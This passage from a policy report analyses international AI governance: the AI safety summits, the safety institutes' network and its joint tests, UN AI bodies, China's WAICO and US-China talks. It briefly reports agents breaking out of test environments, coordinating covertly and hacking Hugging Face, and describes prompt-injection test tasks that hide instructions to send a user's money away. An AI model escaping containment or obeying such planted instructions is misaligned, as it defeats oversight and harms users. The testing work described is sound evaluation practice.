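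One reason may be that nobody had a credible outside option of the kind Morse and Keohane describe, so Russia had little reason to fear that the majority would negotiate elsewhere. Canada named a date and a city in 1996, but no government appears to have done the same in 2026. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that in August the UN and the ICRC were still calling the review conference "the clearest path available".

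There are serious reasons for this reluctance. In 2024 Japan's government said that it wanted effective rules rather than binding ones, and that all states with advanced technology had to take part. Nihon Jiji Shimbun explains that a protocol without Russia, China and North Korea would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. The Baltic states and Poland made a similar complaint about the mine ban. Autonomous weapons might also attract less stigma than mines did, because an inspector can recognize a mine, whereas a remotely piloted drone may become autonomous through a software update.

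Campaigners answer that waiting also does harm, since armies are already using AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that, before the conference ended, some of them called for a new process outside the CCW. The head of the Norwegian Red Cross has urged Norway to prepare one modelled on the Ottawa and Oslo processes. The expert group meets again on 1 March 2027, and its 2028 recommendation on legal force will also need consensus.

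## AI safety summits and the network of AI safety institutes

The closing texts of the civilian AI summits grew from 29 signatories in 2023 to 91 in 2026, while the military AI summits lost supporters. Over the same years, governments stopped using the civilian texts to warn of the dangers that had prompted the first summit.

The host government of each AI summit invites the guests and leads the drafting, and each guest decides whether to endorse the final text. No government has a veto, although a host that wants a particular signature may change the text to get it. Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. A smaller group of friendly governments has also worked together on testing AI models, and since 2024 it has done so through a network of government institutes.

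### China at Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, called the summit to discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. His foreign secretary, James Cleverly, said that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading countries in the field.

Many of the objections to inviting China came from Sunak's own Conservative Party, which was then arguing about alleged Chinese spying in Parliament. HuffPost UK reported that Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, wanted China kept out because it was not part of the "free world". Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control (*UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*) and wanted him to work with allies (Chatham House, *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda*, 2023).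 Sunak replied at the close of the summit that a serious strategy had to begin with all the leading AI powers (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

China signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), along with the United States, 26 other countries and the EU. The signatories included Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Ukraine, but not Russia. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned systems that might not act as people intend. Despite this warning, they promised only to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, write national policies that could differ from one another, and meet again.

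Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, described the arrangements a week later in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). The first day was open to all 28 countries. On the second day, Sunak chaired a "like-mindeds-only" session while ministers from all 28 countries continued in another room. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants in Sunak's session as ten countries, the EU and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The companies agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release.

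Some reports suggested that China had refused to sign up to the testing. Clifford said nobody had asked it to, because the tests were intrusive and the participants needed a history of security cooperation. He also argued that Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China and Western ones had none inside it, so each side could deal with its own firms. That second argument was weaker fifteen months later, when people around the world were using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DW reported that the American vice-president was then warning governments that cheap technology could tie them to an "authoritarian master".

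### Risk thresholds in Seoul

The second summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted in May 2024, again had a smaller and a larger group. The ten countries and the EU from Sunak's closed session signed a leaders' declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. Chinese officials took part in the discussions, but China did not sign. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign either, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. In its *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government welcomed China's part in the talks but did not explain why China had not signed.

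The ministers' statement, reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), is the most specific text of the series. It warns that a model might meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

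Sixteen companies, including at least one from China, also made voluntary commitments in Seoul. Those that had not yet published a framework for measuring the risks of their most advanced models agreed to do so before the French summit. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, said the companies would set the level of risk above which they would not release a model.

China's absence may not explain why the Seoul text went further. The Chinese government had accepted the word "catastrophic" six months earlier, and the Seoul signatories still included India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

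### Two refusals in Paris

France held the third meeting in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that 61 countries and regional blocs signed the closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. China, India, the EU and the African Union were among them, but the United States and Britain refused to sign.

The statement praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. It contained no thresholds and did not mention biological weapons, loss of control or catastrophic harm. Most of the text covered access, jobs and energy use, though the signatories also promised to keep working on the risks AI poses to reliable information.

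The Law Gazette pointed out that the American government did not set out its reasons. According to CSIS, it reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to references to inclusivity and diversity. Vice-President JD Vance, speaking three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, gave a broader explanation of the government's position. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) reports that he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. Vance left after speaking, before President Macron's closing address.

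The British government had nearly the opposite complaint. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the government agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text gave too little "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security. Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied that Britain's refusal to sign the declaration had anything to do with the American refusal (LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025)). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to see what in the text the government disagreed with (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

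The rupture in Paris involved two founders, Britain and the United States. They had announced the first two AI safety institutes at Bletchley, but neither would sign the main text in Paris. The governments that did sign did not agree on anything stronger, at least on severe risks, although the departure of reluctant governments often makes that possible. Given its stated objection, Britain might also have signed a tougher text.

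### Ninety-one endorsements in New Delhi

About 118 countries took part in India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 (The Week, 2026). Observers expected the declaration on Friday, but it came out late on Saturday, 21 February (Fortune, 2026). It had 88 endorsements at first and 91 by March (New India Samachar, *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration*, 2026). The United States and China endorsed the same summit text for the first time since Bletchley. Russia endorsed a summit text for the first time, and the list of endorsers included both Russia and Ukraine, and both Iran and Israel.

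The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) covers seven subjects, including skills, energy efficiency and access to computing resources. Under most of them, governments "take note of" or "recognize" a voluntary project, such as a shared library of tools for making AI trustworthy. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, while "safety" and "risk" do not appear. The passage on security notes that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration. Companies again made voluntary promises, this time about gathering evidence on how people use AI (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, 2026).

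Britain refused to sign the Paris text because it was vague on governance and weak on national security, but it signed the New Delhi text, which is vaguer and weaker on both. It may have signed because refusing alone, without the United States, would have been more awkward, though no British official has said so.

| Summit | Endorsed main text | United States | Britain | China | Severe risks named |
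|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Catastrophic harm, misuse, loss of control |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Chemical and biological weapons, evasion of human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries and blocs | No | No | Yes | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organizations | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

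### The network of institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops methods for testing them. The leaders' group in Seoul said it wanted to link these bodies, and the United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) notes that Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement and were potential members. Kenya joined without having signed the leaders' statement. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* (2024) called China "notable by its absence". Scientists from governments outside the network could attend the San Francisco meeting.

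The network's members agreed to work on safety research, methods for testing models and interpreting the results, and including other countries. Governments and foundations also promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, such as fake images and voices (*FACT SHEET*, NIST, the US standards agency that housed the American institute).

American, British and Singaporean experts led the network's first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They asked it questions on academic subjects, checked whether it invented facts that were not in a text it had been given, and tested it in several languages. They found that small differences in method can change a model's score, which makes results harder to compare when governments test separately. In the second exercise, institutes tested how well models followed safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of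 Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not list the United States among the participants. The department published the page three weeks after Trump took office, so the change of administration probably does not fully explain the US absence.

The network published its third exercise when it met in Vancouver in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). It tested AI agents, which use tools such as email or a banking app to carry out tasks. Britain led a part on cyberattacks, and Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of private information. Again the list of participants does not include the United States. Institutes translated 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools from English into eight languages, including Hindi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and native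 speakers marked the results (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026).

Some tasks were openly criminal, and an agent passed if it refused. Others were harmless but sent the agent to a file or website containing a hidden instruction, for instance to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it ignored the instruction. In a third kind, the agent had to ask for clarification of a vague request or avoid exposing a password.

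The larger of the two models passed 46 percent of the agent tasks on average and the smaller one 23 percent. The best score in any language was 57 percent. In the earlier chat test, the best results were about 99 percent, and even the worst category scored higher than any agent did here. But the tests used different models and tasks, and a model also failed in the agent test if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools. About 30 percent of the harmless tasks in English ended in such execution failures, so the scores partly reflect poor tool use. The institutes ran each task only once.

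The institutes also had two other models mark the agents' behaviour. Their marks differed from the human markers' in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the model and the language, and were usually too lenient. Both models wrongly classified an order to move money out of stolen accounts as a harmless task. These errors matter because any government that hopes to check many models cheaply would have to rely on automated marking.

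The published results identify the tested models only as A and B, and Seah and colleagues stress that they wanted to learn about methods, so no company had to answer for a bad score.

### A new name for the same members

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The United States, its first chair, remained a member (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, saw a draft document that explained the change as a "re-focus" of priorities.

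National governments had already made similar changes. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), American officials said that they take part in the network to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". The United States is therefore unlikely to agree to invite China.

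The work became more methodical in 2026. Early in the year the members agreed that testers should decide what they want to find out before they start, publish enough detail for others to repeat the test, and test in different languages. They could not agree on whether every test should rest on a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm (UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*). This is a large gap, because governments created these bodies in response to particular dangers. Later that year the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, which tells independent testers how to choose tests, make scores comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. Guidance on agents is due next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

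The network has been more stable and productive than the summits. It kept all ten members through the change of government in the United States and the American withdrawals from other bodies in January 2026. Its members have done work that probably none of them would have done alone, such as testing agents in Telugu. Its depth is still modest by Downs and colleagues' measure, because its guidance is voluntary and its members have not agreed on a level of risk that would stop a release. The only international plan for such levels came from the wider group in Seoul. Small groups are usually expected to go further than large ones, and the network has done so in technical work but not in policy.

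### What took severe risks off the agenda

Underdal's law suggests that the summits lost their safety content because they grew, as each new signatory is another government that might object. The overall trend fits, but the early summits do not. The Bletchley signatories included China, India and Saudi Arabia, and they accepted the strongest language of the series. Most of the later arrivals have no company that builds frontier models, so thresholds would not have restricted them. They had other priorities. Governments that worry about being left out of AI altogether want computing power and training, and the New Delhi text is mostly about these. Growth probably weakened the safety content more by shifting the agenda than by adding opponents.

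The hosts' choices explain the break in Paris better than the American election does. The Seoul texts of May 2024 already refer to the coming meeting as the "AI Action Summit", so France had dropped "safety" from the title six months before the election. The change had begun in Seoul, where the leaders gave innovation and inclusivity equal standing with safety. Even at Bletchley, according to Clifford, how broadly to define safety had been among the hardest questions. Macron wanted a summit about opportunity and investment, and India wanted one about development.

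American policy changed too late to shape the Paris agenda, but it probably affected New Delhi. The New Delhi text omits the words "inclusive" and "diversity", which American officials had reportedly disliked in Paris, and refers instead to national sovereignty and "industry-led voluntary measures". India may have chosen this wording for its own reasons, but its drafts are not public. The institutes provide better evidence of American influence, because they gave up the word "safety" after Washington and London had done so at home, although their membership had not grown and no new host had reset their agenda. The American shift has continued since, with The National (2026) reporting that the US standards agency had removed "safety" from the name of its consortium on AI guidelines to match President Trump's plan for AI.

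The hosts seem to have moved the summits away from severe risks, and the change in Washington then made it harder for a later host to put those risks back on the agenda.

### A report without a vote

One product of Bletchley, a report on the state of the science of AI safety, kept its subject and most of its wide participation. All 28 countries at the summit, including China, agreed to support the report and nominate experts for it. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, led the work. The organizers took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and Clifford said most of the experts would come from outside government so that every country could take part on equal terms.

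An interim version of what is now the International AI Safety Report came out before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit. Both full editions cover the subjects that governments dropped from their declarations, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The UN has since set up its own scientific panel.

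The report could keep these subjects because governments do not have to agree on its contents. They nominate advisers, but Bengio and the other writers decide what it says and make no policy recommendations. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, which gives the summaries more political weight but also lets each government try to weaken them. No government has to accept anything in Bengio's report, and the New Delhi declaration, adopted in the same month as the second edition, does not mention it. Even under this arrangement, the United States reportedly declined to back the second edition.

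## The UN's AI dialogue, China's new AI organization and US-China talks

China attended the AI summit at Bletchley Park but not its closed session, and it has never belonged to the network of AI safety institutes. It does take part in three newer arrangements. The UN created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue for all states in 2025. In July 2026 China and 28 other states, none of them in the EU or NATO, founded an AI organization in Shanghai. Two months later the Chinese and American governments agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The United States voted against appointing the UN panel's members and has stayed out of the Shanghai organization, so of the three arrangements it actively supports only the agreement with China.

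### A panel of forty

The General Assembly created both UN bodies by a consensus resolution in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve three-year terms and do not represent their governments. Each year they summarize what research has established about the risks, benefits and effects of AI. Their report may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. It deals only with civilian uses of AI, and the two ambassadors who chair it write a summary under their own names.

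Neither body can make rules, and governments do not have to approve what either one publishes. That probably made the resolution acceptable even to an American government that wanted no international rules on AI. Governments did have to approve the panel's members, and the consensus on the resolution did not extend to that decision. More than 2,600 people applied, and the Secretary-General proposed 40, no more than two of them from any one country. In February 2026 the Assembly approved his list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Two of the panel's members were American, but the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

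The American objection would have stopped the panel under a consensus rule, but the Assembly could decide by vote, so the objection only put the United States on record as an opponent. Outvoting a state also does less harm to a scientific panel than to a treaty, because scientists can summarize published research without any government's cooperation.

The panel resembles the International AI Safety Report in that scientists settle the text, and the report's chairman, Yoshua Bengio, is also one of the panel's 40 members. But the panel covers more than safety and has a formal role in the UN, where it must present its findings at every Dialogue, according to *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The Center notes that the panel released a preliminary report in July 2026 and has started publishing briefs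 on single topics.

One of these briefs, on AI agents that act against their makers' intentions, describes how agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments in July 2026, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026)).

### Two days in Geneva

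The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people took part, from nearly 170 states, well above the number of states at the New Delhi summit. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, calls it the first universal forum with an Assembly mandate in which governments and others can discuss AI governance together.

The co-chairs published a summary of the meeting in September, reporting that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which leaves little for governments to agree on.

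The legal scholars compared the statements delegations submitted. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to respect international human rights law. The statement of the G77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Neither did the statements from Turkey, Japan and a group of states that promotes AI training for poorer countries. This division does not match the usual blocs, since Uruguay belongs to the G77 and Japan is a close American ally. Both countries have signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

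Many governments also called for some coordination of national rules, but the scholars found hardly any proposals for a forum that could keep AI development from threatening peace. They saw more promise in universal access to AI, the theme that came up most consistently. It suits the UN's development work, and they think it could lead to commitments. But that depends on funding that nobody has yet secured. In November, Zambia complained that poorer countries had no guaranteed funds to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

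The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, led by the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because they must also lead talks for governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. Governments could ignore the first summary if they disliked it, but this time they will have to accept or reject shared conclusions, so the talks may run into the same problems as the 2025 review of internet governance.

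In September 2026, while France held the presidency of the UN Security Council, it convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. France argued that AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to obtain, which would bring the subject within the Council's remit. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Unlike the Dialogue, the Council can bind every UN member. But the United States, China and Russia each have a veto, so the Council is very unlikely to restrict American or Chinese companies.

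### The Shanghai organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more states had joined by early August, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, which represents European standards bodies in China.

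| Region | Founding members, 16 July 2026 | Joined by early August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and Russia | Russia, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, China, Pakistan, Oman, Myanmar, Laos, Cambodia, Malaysia, Indonesia | Iran, Vietnam, Brunei |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, South Africa | Sudan, Togo, Tanzania |
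| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are missing, though all three have AI ambitions and good relations with many of the members. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the launch, but the country was not on the August list. Some members also belong to Western-led groups. Kenya is in the network of AI safety institutes, and Georgia has signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

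SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. By current population figures, they have closer to two fifths of the world's people, and China alone accounts for more than 40 percent of that. For most questions of AI safety, the members' share of advanced AI development is a better measure of the organization's breadth. SESEC judges that most members have limited technology of their own, so nearly all of that share comes from China.

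Under the founding agreement, a Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups. Any state may join. The agreement commits the organization to respect national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity", a phrase that in Chinese diplomacy usually means that no country should impose its political values on others. The Global Partnership on AI, which a group of mostly rich countries launched in 2020, asks its members to share democratic values. Because the new organization has no such requirement, Brazil and South Africa can belong to it alongside Iran and Myanmar, but its members have fewer common standards to build on.

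The agreement promises to reduce risks and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI. But the organization's three stated priorities are training and technical help for developing countries, matching countries that need AI products with suppliers, and support for the UN. None of them involves testing models or limiting what companies release. At the launch, President Xi Jinping described how China would keep AI safe and controllable through its own laws and standards, which leaves safety to each government. Guterres went further, calling for mutually recognized governance standards that cover model testing, risk identification and liability, according to Caixin Global.

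China offers members something more concrete than rules. Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with regional blocs such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. The number of training places is fairly small, since each of the other 36 members would get only about 28 a year even if no other countries received any. SESEC compares the organization to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and leaves open whether members will shape its work or simply adopt Chinese standards.

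### What the coding study measures

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, asked how the new organization differs from existing ones. Most of the team work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They chose 15 prominent AI bodies and documents and classified each by who may join. They then gave each one 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on various principles, and combined five of these marks into an index:

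orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score means a body emphasizes rights and safety, and a positive score means it emphasizes sovereignty and development. Another score measures breadth of membership from 0 to 1. A separate score for formal structure gives one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The table shows nine of the 15 cases.

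| Body or document | Who may join | Orientation | Breadth | Formal structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Members of the group | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Dialogue and panel | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Seoul summit | Invited states | −0.5 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Bletchley summit | Invited states | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
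| Network of AI safety institutes | States with shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Council of Europe AI treaty | States with shared values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | EU members | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues find that WAICO is the only multilateral organization that admits any state, has no values test and puts development first. The only other case that combines these features is a declaration China published in 2023. They see WAICO as an example of what Morse and Keohane call competitive regime creation. That description fits WAICO's relation to the Global Partnership better than its relation to the UN, because WAICO promises to support the UN and the UN Secretary-General attended its launch. WAICO has so far issued no rules that could conflict with those of other bodies.

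The index adds points for three principles and subtracts points for two, so a document that stressed all five equally would score +1.0 and appear to favour development. It also treats safety as the opposite of development. Two very different organizations could score +2.0, one with full marks for sovereignty, development and openness and one point for safety, and another with full marks for two of those three and nothing for safety or rights. The plan China published with its proposal lists safety and controllability among its principles, so the score does not show that WAICO neglects safety.

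The study also reports that the bodies that lean towards rights and safety are those that select members for their values. Bletchley is an exception, since it had no values test and included China but has the same orientation score in the study's table as the network of safety institutes.

Critics could object that the sample leaves out universal bodies that work on development, such as the International Telecommunication Union. Guey and colleagues reply that these are technical agencies that would score near the middle of the index, but they did not code any of them.

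A more basic limit is that the study appeared in June 2026, a month before the signing, and so assessed only the proposal for WAICO. It gave WAICO one point out of five for formal structure. By August WAICO had a defined membership and a charter that provided for a secretariat, so the score would now be about three. WAICO's orientation could also change once its Council decides how to spend its money.

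### The vote in November 2026

In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote. The United States proposed one, on safe and trustworthy systems, and China proposed the other, on help for developing countries. Each co-sponsored the other's text. In late November 2026 Russia brought its own draft on AI governance to the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development matters. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on the UN's press release, reports 47 abstentions, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant reports 42. The higher figure is more likely because it brings the total to 183 states, the same number that voted on a text about sand and dust storms at the same session.

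Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. It affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI, and addresses support for the scientific panel and the Dialogue. It also says that human rights must be "respected, protected and promoted" throughout the life of an AI system, closely following a sentence in the 2024 American resolution. Most of the states that voted against the draft had voted for the panel's members in February.

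They objected mainly to the procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks had started. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and Britain said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus. UN negotiators often copy wording from earlier resolutions, so a Russian text adopted now could become a starting point for next year's review of the Global Digital Compact. Governments that had agreed on the panel and the Dialogue by consensus also had little reason to let others reinterpret them by vote.

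The United States voted the same way for different reasons. It argued that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches, and it had also opposed the panel. Russia denied that it was creating duplicate processes. Dmitry Chumakov, its deputy ambassador to the UN, said the draft's supporters wanted to build their digital future without dictates from a few countries and corporations.

Many developing countries were unconvinced by both sides. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained, although it had helped found the Shanghai organization four months earlier. Russia's resolutions on cyber security won more than 100 votes each between 2018 and 2022, so 79 is a weak result by Russian standards. But 79 votes were enough to start the cybercrime negotiations in 2019, and they were enough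 this time too.

The committee's approval is only a recommendation to the full Assembly, which is due to consider the draft in December and normally takes up this committee's texts in the second half of the month. Even if the resolution passes, it will not be binding. It would mainly show that the UN can no longer agree on AI as easily as it did in 2024 and 2025.

### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them in November 2023. The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology companies.

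Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This had been US policy since 2022, so the statement was a bigger step for China. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Seoul text on military AI, which contained a similar passage on nuclear weapons. Neither government proposed a way to verify the other's compliance.

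President Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In Washington they agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match almost word for word, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Their negotiators had already discussed AI during trade consultations just before the summit, as the headline of Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) indicates. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but added that some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating. The two governments also agreed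 to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

Before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Until then, the main governments comparing such methods were members of the safety institutes' network, which does not include China. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

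Like the UN's directory of cyber contacts, the incident channel lets each side warn the other, but neither has publicly promised to do anything in response. Official statements do not say who will staff the channel or what will happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The thresholds matter because a government that reports an incident also reveals a weakness in one of its own companies' models. Without a clear duty to report, each side has a reason to keep quiet.

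In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that AI regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on security risks so that AI would always remain under human control. The American rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through overseas data centres took effect the same day.

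Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had also agreed on military AI. His account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) contains two versions of the commitment. In one, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The second is much weaker, because armies could meet it while letting drones choose their own targets. If the agreement means only this, it is compatible with American diplomats' arguments in Geneva that same week against a binding protocol on autonomous weapons.

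The two governments could agree on these steps without anyone else's consent. Their companies build most of the world's leading AI models, so even a modest arrangement between them would cover more advanced AI development than the 37-member Shanghai organization does. But the arrangement would also depend heavily on two leaders and their countries' wider relations. Bessent presented AI cooperation alongside tariff cuts and farm purchases. In September the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, and it will be on the agenda when they next meet, in Miami in mid-December.

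## What the eight cases share and where they differ

Russia's invasion of Ukraine affected six of the eight negotiations. In the other two, on AI summits and the UN's AI bodies, the United States has been the main dissenter. None of the ruptures ended the talks, but they changed each negotiation's membership and ambition in different ways.

| Case | Rupture | Decision rule | Change in membership | Change in ambition | Position in December 2026 |
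|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | Consensus in Wassenaar; each government decides outside it | None in Wassenaar; allies also coordinate separately | Lower in Wassenaar, higher among allies | Old lists stand; EU and national lists go further |
| Internet governance | Treaty split, 2012; invasion, 2022; American withdrawals, 2026 | Majority vote in UN bodies; no state veto in ICANN | No expulsions; 89 states signed the 2012 treaty and 55 did not | Little change | Permanent forum opens in Nairobi on 14 December |
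| State conduct in cyberspace | Expert talks fail, 2017; invasion, 2022 | UN votes create groups, which then work by consensus | From 25 states to all UN members | Same eleven norms, plus practical measures | One permanent forum |
| Cybercrime | Invasion, 2022 | Two-thirds vote if consensus fails | Nobody left the talks; the United States has not signed | First global treaty, with weaker safeguards than Budapest | 96 signatures, 3 of 40 ratifications |
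| Council of Europe AI treaty | Russia's expulsion, 2022 | Two-thirds vote of member states | Russia out | Lower than the 2021 blueprint | 21 signatures, 1 of 5 ratifications |
| Autonomous weapons | Invasion, 2022; American shift, 2025 | Consensus | No departures | No binding rules before or after | Experts have until 2028 to write an instrument |
| AI safety summits | American and British refusals, 2025 | Each government chooses whether to endorse | From 29 endorsements to 91 | Lower; severe risks dropped | Summits continue, as does the network of institutes |
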